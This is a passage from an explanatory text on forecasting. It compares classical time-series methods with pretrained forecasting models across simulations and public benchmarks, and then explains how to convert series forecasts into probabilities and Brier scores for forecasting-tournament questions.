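Testing on more series does not settle which of two similarly accurate methods is better. Castle and colleagues found that average errors on yearly data varied about as much between forecast dates in M4, which has 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, which has 645. On the yearly M3 series, their two variants of Theta had sMAPEs of 16.00 and 16.10, but leaving out the last observation reversed their order, with sMAPEs of 15.91 and 15.61. The 0.011 difference in OWA between Theta and ETS in M4 is therefore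 a poor reason to prefer one to the other, and it is better to compare them on the frequency and kind of data at hand.

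## Comparisons with pretrained forecasting models

Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA were trained on the M4 series and then forecast those same series. A pretrained forecasting model is trained once on a very large collection of series, and the user applies it to a new series without further training. Google's first TimesFM was trained on 100 billion observations, according to Sen and Zhou (2024) in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*. TimesFM-3, which Jain and Sen (2026) announced in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026, was trained on more than a trillion observations and has 330 million parameters. It rescales a series, cuts it into blocks of 32 values and passes the blocks through a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It outputs nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the median serves as the point forecast.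 Amazon's Chronos-2 is also a transformer, with about 120 million parameters. TiRex, from the company NX-AI, has 35 million parameters and uses a newer form of the LSTM in Smyl's hybrid.

Developers train these models on many of the same public datasets that benchmarks use. A model that trained on the test values may reproduce them from memory. Even training on the earlier part of a test series gives a model an advantage that it would not have on a user's own data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which reports that of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training collection. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

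### A simulation with nine known processes

In October 2026, Ebrahim and El-Kotory avoided this problem by generating the test series themselves. No model could have memorised them, although TimesFM-3 was trained partly on artificial series and may have learned similar patterns. For five of the nine processes used to generate the series, auto ARIMA or ETS could in principle find the exact model. Neither could do so for three others: a level that jumps once, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. The ninth process has changing volatility, so an ARIMA model can give the right point forecasts for it but not the right intervals.

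Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 200 series from each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in total. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods ran at their default settings and received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. Ebrahim and El-Kotory fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five predictions in a written protocol on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts. They kept the protocol in their own archive, so readers have to rely on the file's date to confirm the timing.

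TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 scenarios, where a scenario is one process at one length. A classical method had the lowest in the other 20:

| Process | Scenarios led by TimesFM-3 | Leaders of the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| One autoregressive term | 4 of 4 | |
| One autoregressive and one moving-average term | 3 of 4 | Auto ARIMA |
| Wandering with drift | 0 of 4 | Random walk, Theta, average of three models, auto ARIMA |
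| Seasonal ARIMA, monthly | 0 of 4 | Seasonal naive, auto ARIMA (3) |
| ETS(A,A,A), monthly | 0 of 4 | Seasonal naive, auto ARIMA (2), average of three models |
| Level with one jump | 2 of 4 | ETS (2) |
| Growth that levels off | 1 of 4 | Auto ARIMA, Theta, random walk |
| Intermittent demand | 4 of 4 | |
| One autoregressive term, changing volatility | 2 of 4 | Auto ARIMA (2) |

The three-model average weights Theta, ETS and auto ARIMA equally. TimesFM-3 led in none of the 12 scenarios with drift or seasonality. Four of its 16 leads were on intermittent demand, where an all-zero forecast has an even lower MASE. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory resampled the series, its total number of leads ranged from 13 to 20.

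They had predicted that the classical methods would win on their own processes, by the widest margin with 24 observations. At that length, however, TimesFM-3 was usually ahead or close to the best method. On the process with one autoregressive term, its MASE of 1.417 was about 5% below auto ARIMA's. But the ARIMA model with the correct orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA scenarios. Much of auto ARIMA's deficit on short series therefore comes from having to select the orders.

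On the seasonal ARIMA process, auto ARIMA's errors were 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's once it had at least four yearly cycles. On the ETS process they were 4% to 12% lower. Seasonal naive also beat TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA series at every length, with a MASE of 1.01 to 1.05 against 1.12 to 1.32. TimesFM-3 had to work out the yearly cycle from the data, but its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios when Ebrahim and El-Kotory supplied the month of the year as an extra input.

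### Wins, losses and worst cases

Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared TimesFM-3 with each of five classical methods in all 36 scenarios, which gives 180 comparisons. After a correction for the number of tests, 132 showed a significant difference, and 113 of those favoured TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 won 27 comparisons against the average of three models and lost 3. Auto ARIMA was the only classical method that it did not clearly beat, with 11 comparisons won, 9 lost and 16 undecided. The design could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6%, so these results do not show that the two methods are equally accurate.

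TimesFM-3 stood out more for its lack of bad failures. For each scenario, Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided a method's average MASE by that of the best method. On the seasonal ARIMA series with 24 observations, for example, seasonal naive was the best method and auto ARIMA's ratio was 2.22. The last column of the table leaves out the two seasonal processes at 24 observations, where automatic ARIMA and ETS almost never include a season:

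| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Auto ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three models | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. This consistency is useful to someone who has thousands of dissimilar series and no time to check them. However, Ebrahim and El-Kotory chose this worst-case measure after seeing the results, and it depends on which methods are compared.

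One of their own checks shows how much the worst ratio depends on the benchmark. They let the classical methods test for seasonality, as M4 did, instead of giving them the period. Auto ARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58, against 1.55 for TimesFM-3, although auto ARIMA had not improved. The test cannot run on 24 observations, so seasonal naive ran without the period in that scenario. Its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26, and it was no longer the benchmark there.

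The other pretrained models had higher worst ratios than TimesFM-3, at 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 (the previous version), 2.24 for TiRex and 2.75 for Chronos-2. By this measure, they were about as risky as auto ARIMA or riskier. Against auto ARIMA, Chronos-2 won 10 comparisons and lost 10, and TiRex won 9 and lost 12.

Drawing the parameters at random for each series, adding outliers and using noise with more extreme values left the pattern much the same. TimesFM-3 led in 14 to 19 scenarios. Its worst ratio was 1.49 to 1.56, compared with 2.09 or more for every classical method with a known period.

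The interval results were similar. Averaged over the processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes at every length, but the share ranged from 58% to 92% in individual scenarios. The typical gap from 80% was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for auto ARIMA and 10.1 for ETS. After a jump in level, TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide as the classical ones and still contained more than 80% of outcomes.

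### Forecasts beyond two years

Twelve steps is a short horizon for monthly data, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory also generated series with 48 values to forecast. Leaving out the process that levels off, these were the worst ratios:

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | Auto ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13 to 24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25 to 48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

They left that process out because the pretrained models failed badly on it. With 200 observations, the series had already flattened at a value of about 200 before the forecast began. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, and Chronos-2's fell to 146. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, compared with 2.51 for auto ARIMA and 1.11 for the random walk. Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not establish why the forecasts declined. Anyone who uses such a model for three or four years of monthly values should plot the forecast next to the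 recent level and check whether a fall of that size has any basis in the data.

### Long monthly series from M4

Ebrahim and El-Kotory then tested the methods on 1,000 real monthly series from M4, each with at least 120 past observations. They forecast the official 18-month test period and added the published forecasts of the leading M4 entries. The last column gives the interval score for 80% intervals, where lower is better. The M4 entrants did not publish 80% intervals.

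| Method | OWA | MSIS, 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 | – |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.848 | – |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 4.40 |
| SCUM | 0.858 | – |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 4.47 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 4.54 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and auto ARIMA | 0.868 | 4.76 |
| Auto ARIMA | 0.891 | 4.91 |
| ETS | 0.900 | 4.98 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 5.36 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 6.56 |

TimesFM-3 was 3% more accurate than auto ARIMA and less than 1% more accurate than the average of three classical models. FFORMA was more accurate than all the pretrained models, but it had learned its weights from M4 itself. The M4 entries' scores on this sample differ by up to 0.03 from their scores on all monthly series, which is as large as most of the gaps between the top methods. In a test on the ranks of 22 methods, TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex and the average of the three classical models did not differ significantly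 from FFORMA, while auto ARIMA and ETS did.

Contamination could have helped the pretrained models here. Google's documented training data exclude M4's monthly series, but Google has not documented the artificial part of that data. Amazon trained the original Chronos models on M4's monthly series, without the last 18 months. Ebrahim and El-Kotory did not check the training data of Chronos-2 or TiRex, so they treat the M4 results as secondary evidence.

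They also gave every method only the last part of each series. The table shows the MASE over the same 18 months:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Average of three models | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| ETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
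| Auto ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With two years of data, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than auto ARIMA's and 5% lower than that of the three-model average. This may be because a pretrained model does not have to estimate 12 monthly effects from 24 observations, though the experiment cannot confirm it. With four years or more, the three-model average matched TimesFM-3's accuracy to within about 1%.

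### American economic series after the training data

Testing a model on real data from after its training period is the best protection against memorised answers. Ebrahim and El-Kotory used 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a public database of American economic statistics. Each method received the 240 months to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in November 2023, so it cannot have memorised the outcomes, although it may have trained on earlier values of the same series.

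Auto ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.540. TiRex and the average of three models both had 0.556, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The medians for auto ARIMA (0.411) and TimesFM-3 (0.426) were much closer, because a few very poor forecasts raised TimesFM-3's mean. In those forecasts, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement much too far, as with the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024. The difference between TimesFM-3 and auto ARIMA was not statistically significant, and TimesFM-3 was significantly better only than seasonal naive.

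TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the forecast period, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeated the comparison from November 2025 onwards. Auto ARIMA was again first, with a MASE of 0.722 against 0.857 for TimesFM-3. Each test uses a single starting date, and economic series tend to change direction together, so a different year might have favoured a method that extends recent movements.

The real-data tests cover only monthly series with at least ten years of history, and the simulation covers only processes the researchers chose. They measured how well the simulated series represent M4 by comparing features such as the strength of trend and seasonality. The nine fixed processes resembled 48.5% of the monthly M4 sample, and the versions with random parameters resembled 75.8%. But the simulation did not help predict whether TimesFM-3 or auto ARIMA would be more accurate on a particular M4 series,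 as the correlation between predicted and actual relative accuracy was 0.06.

### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Two public benchmarks cover a much wider range of data. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) has 97 tasks in seven fields, at frequencies from seconds to years. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, ranked 16 methods on it, none of them pretrained. The ranks are averages over tasks, based on the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution, and 1 is best:

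| Method | All tasks | Economics and finance |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, a neural network trained on each dataset | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| Auto ARIMA | 8.62 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.68 | 7.50 |
| Theta | 10.52 | 4.50 |
| ETS | 10.90 | 5.67 |
| Random walk | 13.09 | 10.17 |

Auto ARIMA nearly matched the best neural network on economic and financial data, a category with only six datasets. Over all tasks, ETS ranked below seasonal naive. In a separate comparison of pretrained models from September 2026, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) report in *t0* that TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.667 on GIFT-Eval, where seasonal naive is 1. Chronos-2 had 0.698 and TiRex 0.716. Meyer, Sole and colleagues left out the classical methods because the pretrained models consistently outperform them on these benchmarks.

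The second benchmark comes from Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*. It has 100 tasks and scores each method by its skill, the percentage by which it reduces the error of seasonal naive. The probabilistic score uses nine quantiles. TimesFM-3's figure is from Meyer and colleagues, and the others are from the current version of *fev-bench*:

| Method | Skill, point forecasts | Skill, probabilistic forecasts |
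|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | – | 48.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 42.6 |
| SCUM | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| Auto ARIMA | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| Theta | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| ETS | 2.3 | −26.8 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random walk | −16.7 | −45.4 |

Chronos-2's point forecasts had 64.5% of the seasonal naive method's error, compared with 88.4% for auto ARIMA, so Chronos-2's typical error was about 27% lower. For probabilistic forecasts, TimesFM-3's error was about 35% lower than auto ARIMA's. These gaps are far larger than any on the monthly M4 series. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that pretrained models also took the top five places among 29 methods on the September 2026 leaderboard, led by TimesFM-3.

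ETS had much lower probabilistic skill than Theta, yet it won more of its pairings (33% compared with 28%). Extremely poor intervals on a few tasks probably lowered its skill score, so anyone who runs ETS unattended on high-frequency data should check the width of its intervals.

Contamination probably does not explain the pretrained models' lead. Developers must report which *fev-bench* tasks overlap with their training data, and the organisers replace the results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no overlap. This rule depends on honest reporting. In a check that excluded Moirai-2.0, which had 28 overlapping tasks, removing the ten tasks reported by at least one of the other models did not change the ranking of those models. Meyer and colleagues also report results on TIME, a benchmark built from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had not used. TimesFM-3's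 MASE there was 0.640 relative to seasonal naive, slightly better than on GIFT-Eval.

The type of data explains more. Only 17 of the 100 *fev-bench* tasks use monthly, quarterly or yearly series, which make up 95% of M4. Most of the rest are daily, hourly or more frequent records of energy use, computer systems, traffic and sales. These series often have both daily and weekly cycles, and thousands of past values that a large network can use. An automatic ARIMA model handles only one seasonal period. Shchur and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when every field or frequency group had equal weight, but the lead could still be smaller on economic data.

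Their settings also put the classical methods at a disadvantage. To save time, they gave these methods only the last 1,000 observations and limited the seasonal period to 200. With five-minute data, 1,000 observations cover about three and a half days, and the daily cycle of 288 steps exceeds the limit. Auto ARIMA still ran out of time on four tasks and ETS on three, and both were assigned the seasonal naive method's score on those tasks. Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192 observations.

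Chronos-2 also benefited from related series such as prices, promotions or weather. On the 42 tasks that included them, its probabilistic skill was 47.0 with them and 40.9 without. The classical programs in the comparison used only past values of the series being forecast.

Pretrained models therefore lead clearly on high-frequency data with long histories and on tasks where related series contain useful information. Their lead is smaller on monthly series with only two years of data. For long monthly economic series, neither the M4 sample nor the data from 2025 and 2026 gives a good reason to replace an average of classical models.

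### Computing time and licences

Pretrained models are much faster than auto ARIMA. On the seasonal series that took auto ARIMA 2.4 seconds each, TimesFM-3 took 25 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and 47 on an ordinary processor, less than half the time of ETS. The classical programs used one processor core each and TimesFM-3 used 12 threads, so the gap in total computing work is smaller than the gap in running time.

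A company may not be able to use the most accurate model, TimesFM-3, because Google released its weights for non-commercial use only and requires a separate licence for commercial use. The weights of TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 have an open licence that allows commercial use. Both models had much higher worst ratios than TimesFM-3 in the simulation, but the three had practically the same OWA on the long monthly M4 series (0.864 for TimesFM-2.5, 0.860 for Chronos-2 and 0.862 for TimesFM-3).

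## Turning a series forecast into probabilities for a tournament question

Converting a series forecast into probabilities for a question's answers is simple arithmetic once you have the right data and model, and most bad forecasts come from problems with the data.

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, programs had to do the whole job without help. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, describe a module they built for one team. It found the data for each question by comparing the question's title with prepared templates. The team's later system covered more questions. According to Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, about 45% of the questions clearly corresponded to a single time series. Most questions about elections or resignations did not.

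### The procedure

A person can follow the same steps by hand:

1. Find the source that the question's rules name, and use that one. A 2018 question asked for the closing spot price of Brent crude oil on 31 May according to the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency. The futures price on a news site is a different series.
2. Build the series in the units of the question. If it asks for a monthly average, average the daily values. If it asks for deaths in a month, add up the event records. Leave out the current month if it is incomplete, because half a month's total looks like a collapse and a random walk would carry it forward.
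3. Count the steps from the last observation (not from today) to the resolution date. Oil prices exist only for trading days, so five weeks are 25 steps, not 35.
4. Fit the model, using logarithms if the series is always positive and tends to move in percentages.
5. Take the predictive distribution at the resolution date. If the program prints only an interval and assumes normal errors, the width gives the standard deviation. The multipliers in the textbook section *Prediction intervals* are 1.28 for 80% and 1.96 for 95%, so an 80% interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide.
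6. Split the distribution at the thresholds between answers. The probability of an answer is the chance of a value below its upper limit minus the chance of a value below its lower limit.

### An invented oil-price question

Suppose the last oil price is 76 dollars and the question resolves in 25 trading days. The possible answers are below 70, 70 to 75, 75 to 80, 80 to 85, and above 85. The model is a random walk in the log price. For small moves, a log change is close to a percentage change. If daily log changes have a standard deviation of 0.02, the change over 25 days has a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{25}=0.10$.

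The model has no drift. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, warns that the usual estimate of drift depends heavily on how much history the forecaster uses. With 250 daily changes, the standard error of the daily drift is $0.02/\sqrt{250}=0.0013$. Over 25 days that error grows to 0.03, nearly a third of the standard deviation of the noise, $0.02\sqrt{25}=0.10$.

The chance that the price ends below a threshold $c$ is

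$$P(\text{price}<c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(c/76)}{0.10}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution:

| Threshold | Log distance from 76 | Chance of ending below |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −0.082 | 0.205 |
| 75 | −0.013 | 0.447 |
| 80 | 0.051 | 0.696 |
| 85 | 0.112 | 0.868 |

Subtracting each chance from the next gives probabilities of about 0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.13.

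### Totals and averages that are partly known

Many questions cover a whole month and stay open during it. Once part of the month has passed, only the remaining days are uncertain, so the forecaster subtracts the total so far from each threshold and forecasts the rest.

Suppose a question asks whether a country will record more than 100 protests in June, and protests have averaged 3 a day. If protests occur independently at a steady rate, the monthly total follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 90, and the chance of more than 100 is about 1 in 7. By the end of 12 June, the official count is 45. The total will pass 100 only if there are at least 56 protests in the remaining 18 days. The expected number for those days is 54, so the chance is now about 2 in 5. It is higher if the busy start means that the daily rate has risen.

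Uncertainty about the average of a price shrinks even faster. In a month of 21 trading days with daily changes of 2%, the standard deviation of the monthly average is about 5.5% just before the first day and 1.9% after 11 days. Treating the remaining daily errors as independent gives the wrong figure, because a price that rises tomorrow usually stays higher for the rest of the month. The safest method is to simulate several thousand daily paths, average each one together with the known days, and count how many averages fall within each answer.

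Beger and Ward point out that a model fitted to monthly data makes only one or two distinct forecasts on a question open for a month or two, while a person can use news from within the month.

### Levels crossed before a date

Suppose the question is instead whether oil will trade above 85 at any time in the next 25 trading days. The chance of ending above 85 is 0.13, but the price could also pass 85 and fall back. For a random walk without drift, a path that has just reached 85 is equally likely to end above or below it. Half the paths that reach 85 end above it, so the chance of reaching it is twice 0.13, or about 0.26.

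This doubling rule assumes that someone watches the price continuously. If only daily closing prices count, some crossings between closes go unrecorded. *Continuity correction for barrier options in jump-diffusion models* (2010) gives the standard adjustment, which moves the threshold further away by about 0.58 times the standard deviation of one step, and proves that it also works for prices that sometimes jump. Here the log distance to 85 grows from 0.112 to 0.124, and the chance of at least one close above 85 falls to about 0.22.

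For a model with drift, seasonality or changing volatility, simulation is easier than a formula. With 10,000 simulated paths and a true probability of 0.22, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.004. The forecaster should also check whether the price has already crossed the level since the question opened, and rerun the forecast as the deadline approaches, because the price has less time left to cross.

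### The two Brier scores

With $R$ possible answers, the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{i=1}^{R}(f_i-o_i)^2 ,$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast probability of answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If the oil price ends at 78, the forecast above scores 0.71. Equal probabilities on all five answers would score 0.80.

This score ignores the order of the answers. A forecaster who was certain of 80 to 85 and one who was certain of a price below 70 would both score 2, although the first was much closer. For questions with ordered answers, the competition therefore used a different version. It splits the answers into two groups at each threshold, calculates the Brier score of each two-way forecast, and averages the results:

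$$\text{ordered Brier}=\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{k=1}^{R-1}2\,(F_k-O_k)^2 .$$

$F_k$ is the forecast probability of ending below threshold $k$, and $O_k$ is 1 if the value did end below it and 0 otherwise. For a price of 78:

| Threshold | Forecast chance below | Outcome | Two-way Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.084 |
| 75 | 0.447 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 80 | 0.696 | 1 | 0.185 |
| 85 | 0.868 | 1 | 0.035 |

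The average is about 0.18. A certain forecast of 80 to 85 would score 0.5, and one of a price below 70 would score 1. Equal probabilities would score 0.20 on the same outcome, only slightly worse than 0.18, because the middle answer is never far from any of the others. If the price ended above 85, the same oil forecast would score 0.74. An ordered score is therefore only meaningful when compared with the score of another forecast on the same question.

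Both versions are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to forecast events, divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap comes from evidence the forecaster did not find, for example when the oil price used is a week old. The reporting gap comes from turning the evidence into the wrong probabilities, for example by making an interval too narrow.

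The competition averaged each question's score over all the days it was open and carried the last forecast forward on days without a new one. An outdated forecast therefore kept hurting the score until the forecaster replaced it.

### Why the width of the interval matters more

M4's main ranking scored only the point forecast. In a question tournament, the width of the distribution determines how much probability goes to the outer answers. The table changes one part of the oil forecast at a time. The last column is the average ordered Brier score the forecast would get if the original distribution were the true one:

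| Forecast | Below 70 | 70–75 | 75–80 | 80–85 | Above 85 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 76, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.368 |
| Centre 77, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.372 |
| Centre 76, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.400 |
| Centre 76, standard deviation 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.394 |
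| Equal probabilities | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.376 |

Moving the forecast's centre by a dollar hardly matters, but halving its width makes it worse than assigning equal probabilities. The centre would have to be about 3 dollars off to hurt the forecast as much. On a price series, auto ARIMA, ETS and the random walk usually put the centre within a dollar of one another, so they differ mainly in width.

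### Why model intervals are too narrow

According to *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016), the standard formulas typically count only the random error of each observation. Leaving out uncertainty about the model and its coefficients made auto ARIMA's intervals too narrow. The formulas also leave out the chance that the future will not behave like the past. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) adds the well-known tendency of models to fit old data better than they predict new data.

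*Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, reports that 95% intervals from ETS models may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. If the errors are normal, the true standard deviation is 1.3 to 1.9 times the model's estimate. At 71% coverage, the intervals are nearly as bad as those with the halved width in the table.

Widening every interval by a fixed factor is a poor remedy because not all of them are too narrow. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained too few outcomes with 24 observations, but at least 80% on average with 96 or more. A past jump in level makes the intervals far too wide, as it did for auto ARIMA. Ebrahim and El-Kotory conclude that no method gave reliable 80% intervals on all nine processes.

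### Correcting intervals with past errors

A forecaster can replace the model's assumptions with a record of how far its forecasts have missed. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested this in August 2026 on the 14,407 monthly M4 series with at least 27 years of data. They compared four corrections with the default normal distributions that R's Theta, ETS and auto ARIMA programs produce:

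- Historical simulation adds past errors, with their signs, to the new forecast and reads the probabilities off the result.
- Conformal prediction does the same with the sizes of the errors, so its intervals are symmetric.
- Quantile regression fits a separate line for each percentile, relating past outcomes to past forecasts.
- GARCH, a model of changing volatility, lets recent large errors widen the next interval.

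They ran each correction on two kinds of past error. In-sample errors are the residuals of the fitted model. Out-of-sample errors come from refitting the model at each past month and forecasting the next one. The table shows how much each correction improved the continuous ranked probability score, which works like the ordered Brier score with a threshold at every possible value. Results are averages over 1 to 12 months ahead:

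| Correction | Theta, in-sample | Theta, out-of-sample | ETS, in-sample | ETS, out-of-sample | ARIMA, in-sample | ARIMA, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Quantile regression | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| GARCH | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

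Every correction helped on average, though some GARCH versions were worse than the default at longer horizons. In-sample errors worked better in 11 of the 12 pairs, even though forecasters usually trust out-of-sample errors more. Part of the reason may be that the in-sample versions used 72 more errors. They were also much faster to compute. With ARIMA, producing the out-of-sample errors for one series took 3.3 minutes, compared with 1.1 seconds for a single fit.

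Zaborowski and colleagues rescaled the in-sample distributions to the standard deviation that the model calculates for each horizon. With historical simulation, the correction therefore changes the shape of the distribution but not its standard deviation, so these results do not show that in-sample errors can fix an interval of the wrong width. The out-of-sample versions take their one-month width from real forecast errors but still rely on the model for how fast the width grows.

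A forecaster who doubts the width of a prediction interval needs forecast errors at the question's own horizon. In 1988, Gardner measured the variance of the errors separately at each horizon and set the width with Chebyshev's inequality, a deliberately cautious rule that makes a 95% interval 2.3 times as wide as the normal formula does. On the 111 series he tested, 95.8% of later values fell inside these intervals.

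For the oil question, this means forecasting 25 trading days ahead from many past dates and recording the log errors. Forecasts that start a day apart share 24 of their 25 days, so they are almost the same test, and five years of prices contain only about 50 separate windows. If the typical (root mean square) error in those windows is 0.125 and the model's standard deviation is 0.10, the standard deviation should be raised to 0.125. The probability of a price below 70 then rises from 0.21 to 0.26, and that of a price above 85 from 0.13 to 0.19. A standard deviation estimated from 50 windows is uncertain by about 10%, so a gap of a few percent is no reason to change the model's figure.

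### How the procedure goes wrong

Some agencies revise old figures when they publish new ones. Benjamin and colleagues name the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and OPEC, the oil producers' group. The history then consists of revised values, while the question may resolve on a first release. If revisions smooth the series, the history has too little noise and the model's interval is too narrow. A forecaster can spot the problem by downloading the same month's figure twice, some weeks apart, and getting different numbers. A forecaster who has saved copies of each release can build a series of first releases only. Modelling the revisions is harder than this. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) treats first and final values as separate targets. In its tests on artificial data, a simple linear model of revisions had a mean error of 1.23 on the final values,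 compared with 1.01 for a plain autoregression.

A stale feed has a last observation older than the source's publication schedule allows, or ends in a run of identical values. If the oil feed stopped five trading days ago, the price has typically moved by about 4.5%, or more than 3 dollars, since then. The forecast interval will also be too narrow if the program counts its steps from today instead of from the last observation. Fetching the missing values by hand solves both problems.

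When an official source is hard to download, as OPEC's monthly PDF reports were for Beger and Ward, forecasters may want to use a substitute. They can check it by plotting it against the official figures for the months when both exist. A constant gap is easy to correct, but if the gap varies by more than the width of an answer range, the substitute is useless for that question.

A normal distribution fits small counts poorly. If a country averages 2 attacks a month, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the Poisson distribution puts 8% of its probability below zero. It also puts the chance of 6 or more attacks at 0.7%, compared with 1.7% under the Poisson distribution. A lower interval limit below zero is the usual sign of this problem. Conflict data are often more spread out than the Poisson distribution allows, because attacks come in waves. If the variance of the monthly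 counts is well above their mean, a negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the spread, is a better choice. If the forecaster uses a continuous distribution for whole-number counts, the cut between "2 or fewer" and "3 or more" belongs at 2.5.

Bad data often produce a near-certain forecast. If a broken feed repeats the same value for weeks, the model estimates almost no noise and puts nearly all the probability on one answer. Benjamin and colleagues found that such extreme forecasts were sometimes very good but more often very bad. A probability above about 95% with weeks to go is a reason to check the raw series and how often it has moved by more than the distance to the nearest threshold over as many steps as remain.

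An unattended program can limit the damage from overconfident forecasts by mixing them with equal probabilities. With five answers and a 10% weight on equal probabilities, a forecast that gives one answer a probability of 1 becomes 0.92 on that answer and 0.02 on each of the others. This raises the unordered Brier score by 0.008 if the forecast was right and lowers it by 0.19 if it was wrong, so mixing improves the average score on such forecasts if more than about 4% of them are wrong.

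## Results in tournaments of forecasting questions

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested automatic and human forecasts on the same questions in two trials, one from March to September 2018 and one from April to November 2019. The published comparisons come from the team that built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), one of the competing systems. The team therefore evaluated its own models, although IARPA's rules determined the questions and the scoring.

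### The SAGE platform

The SAGE platform showed people each question together with the source that would determine the answer. In an example from *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019), forecasters had to say whether Japan's Nikkei 225 share index would close on 11 January 2019 below 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, or above 21,750. For such a question, the platform could chart past values, add a model's forecast and let the user switch between models. For a question such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer a military attack, it showed how often similar events had happened before.

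The rules allowed the team to fix bugs in its forecasting program but not to choose or tune a model for a particular question. In 2019, new data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before people could see the questions that depended on them, which left no time to build a specialised model.

### The 2018 trial

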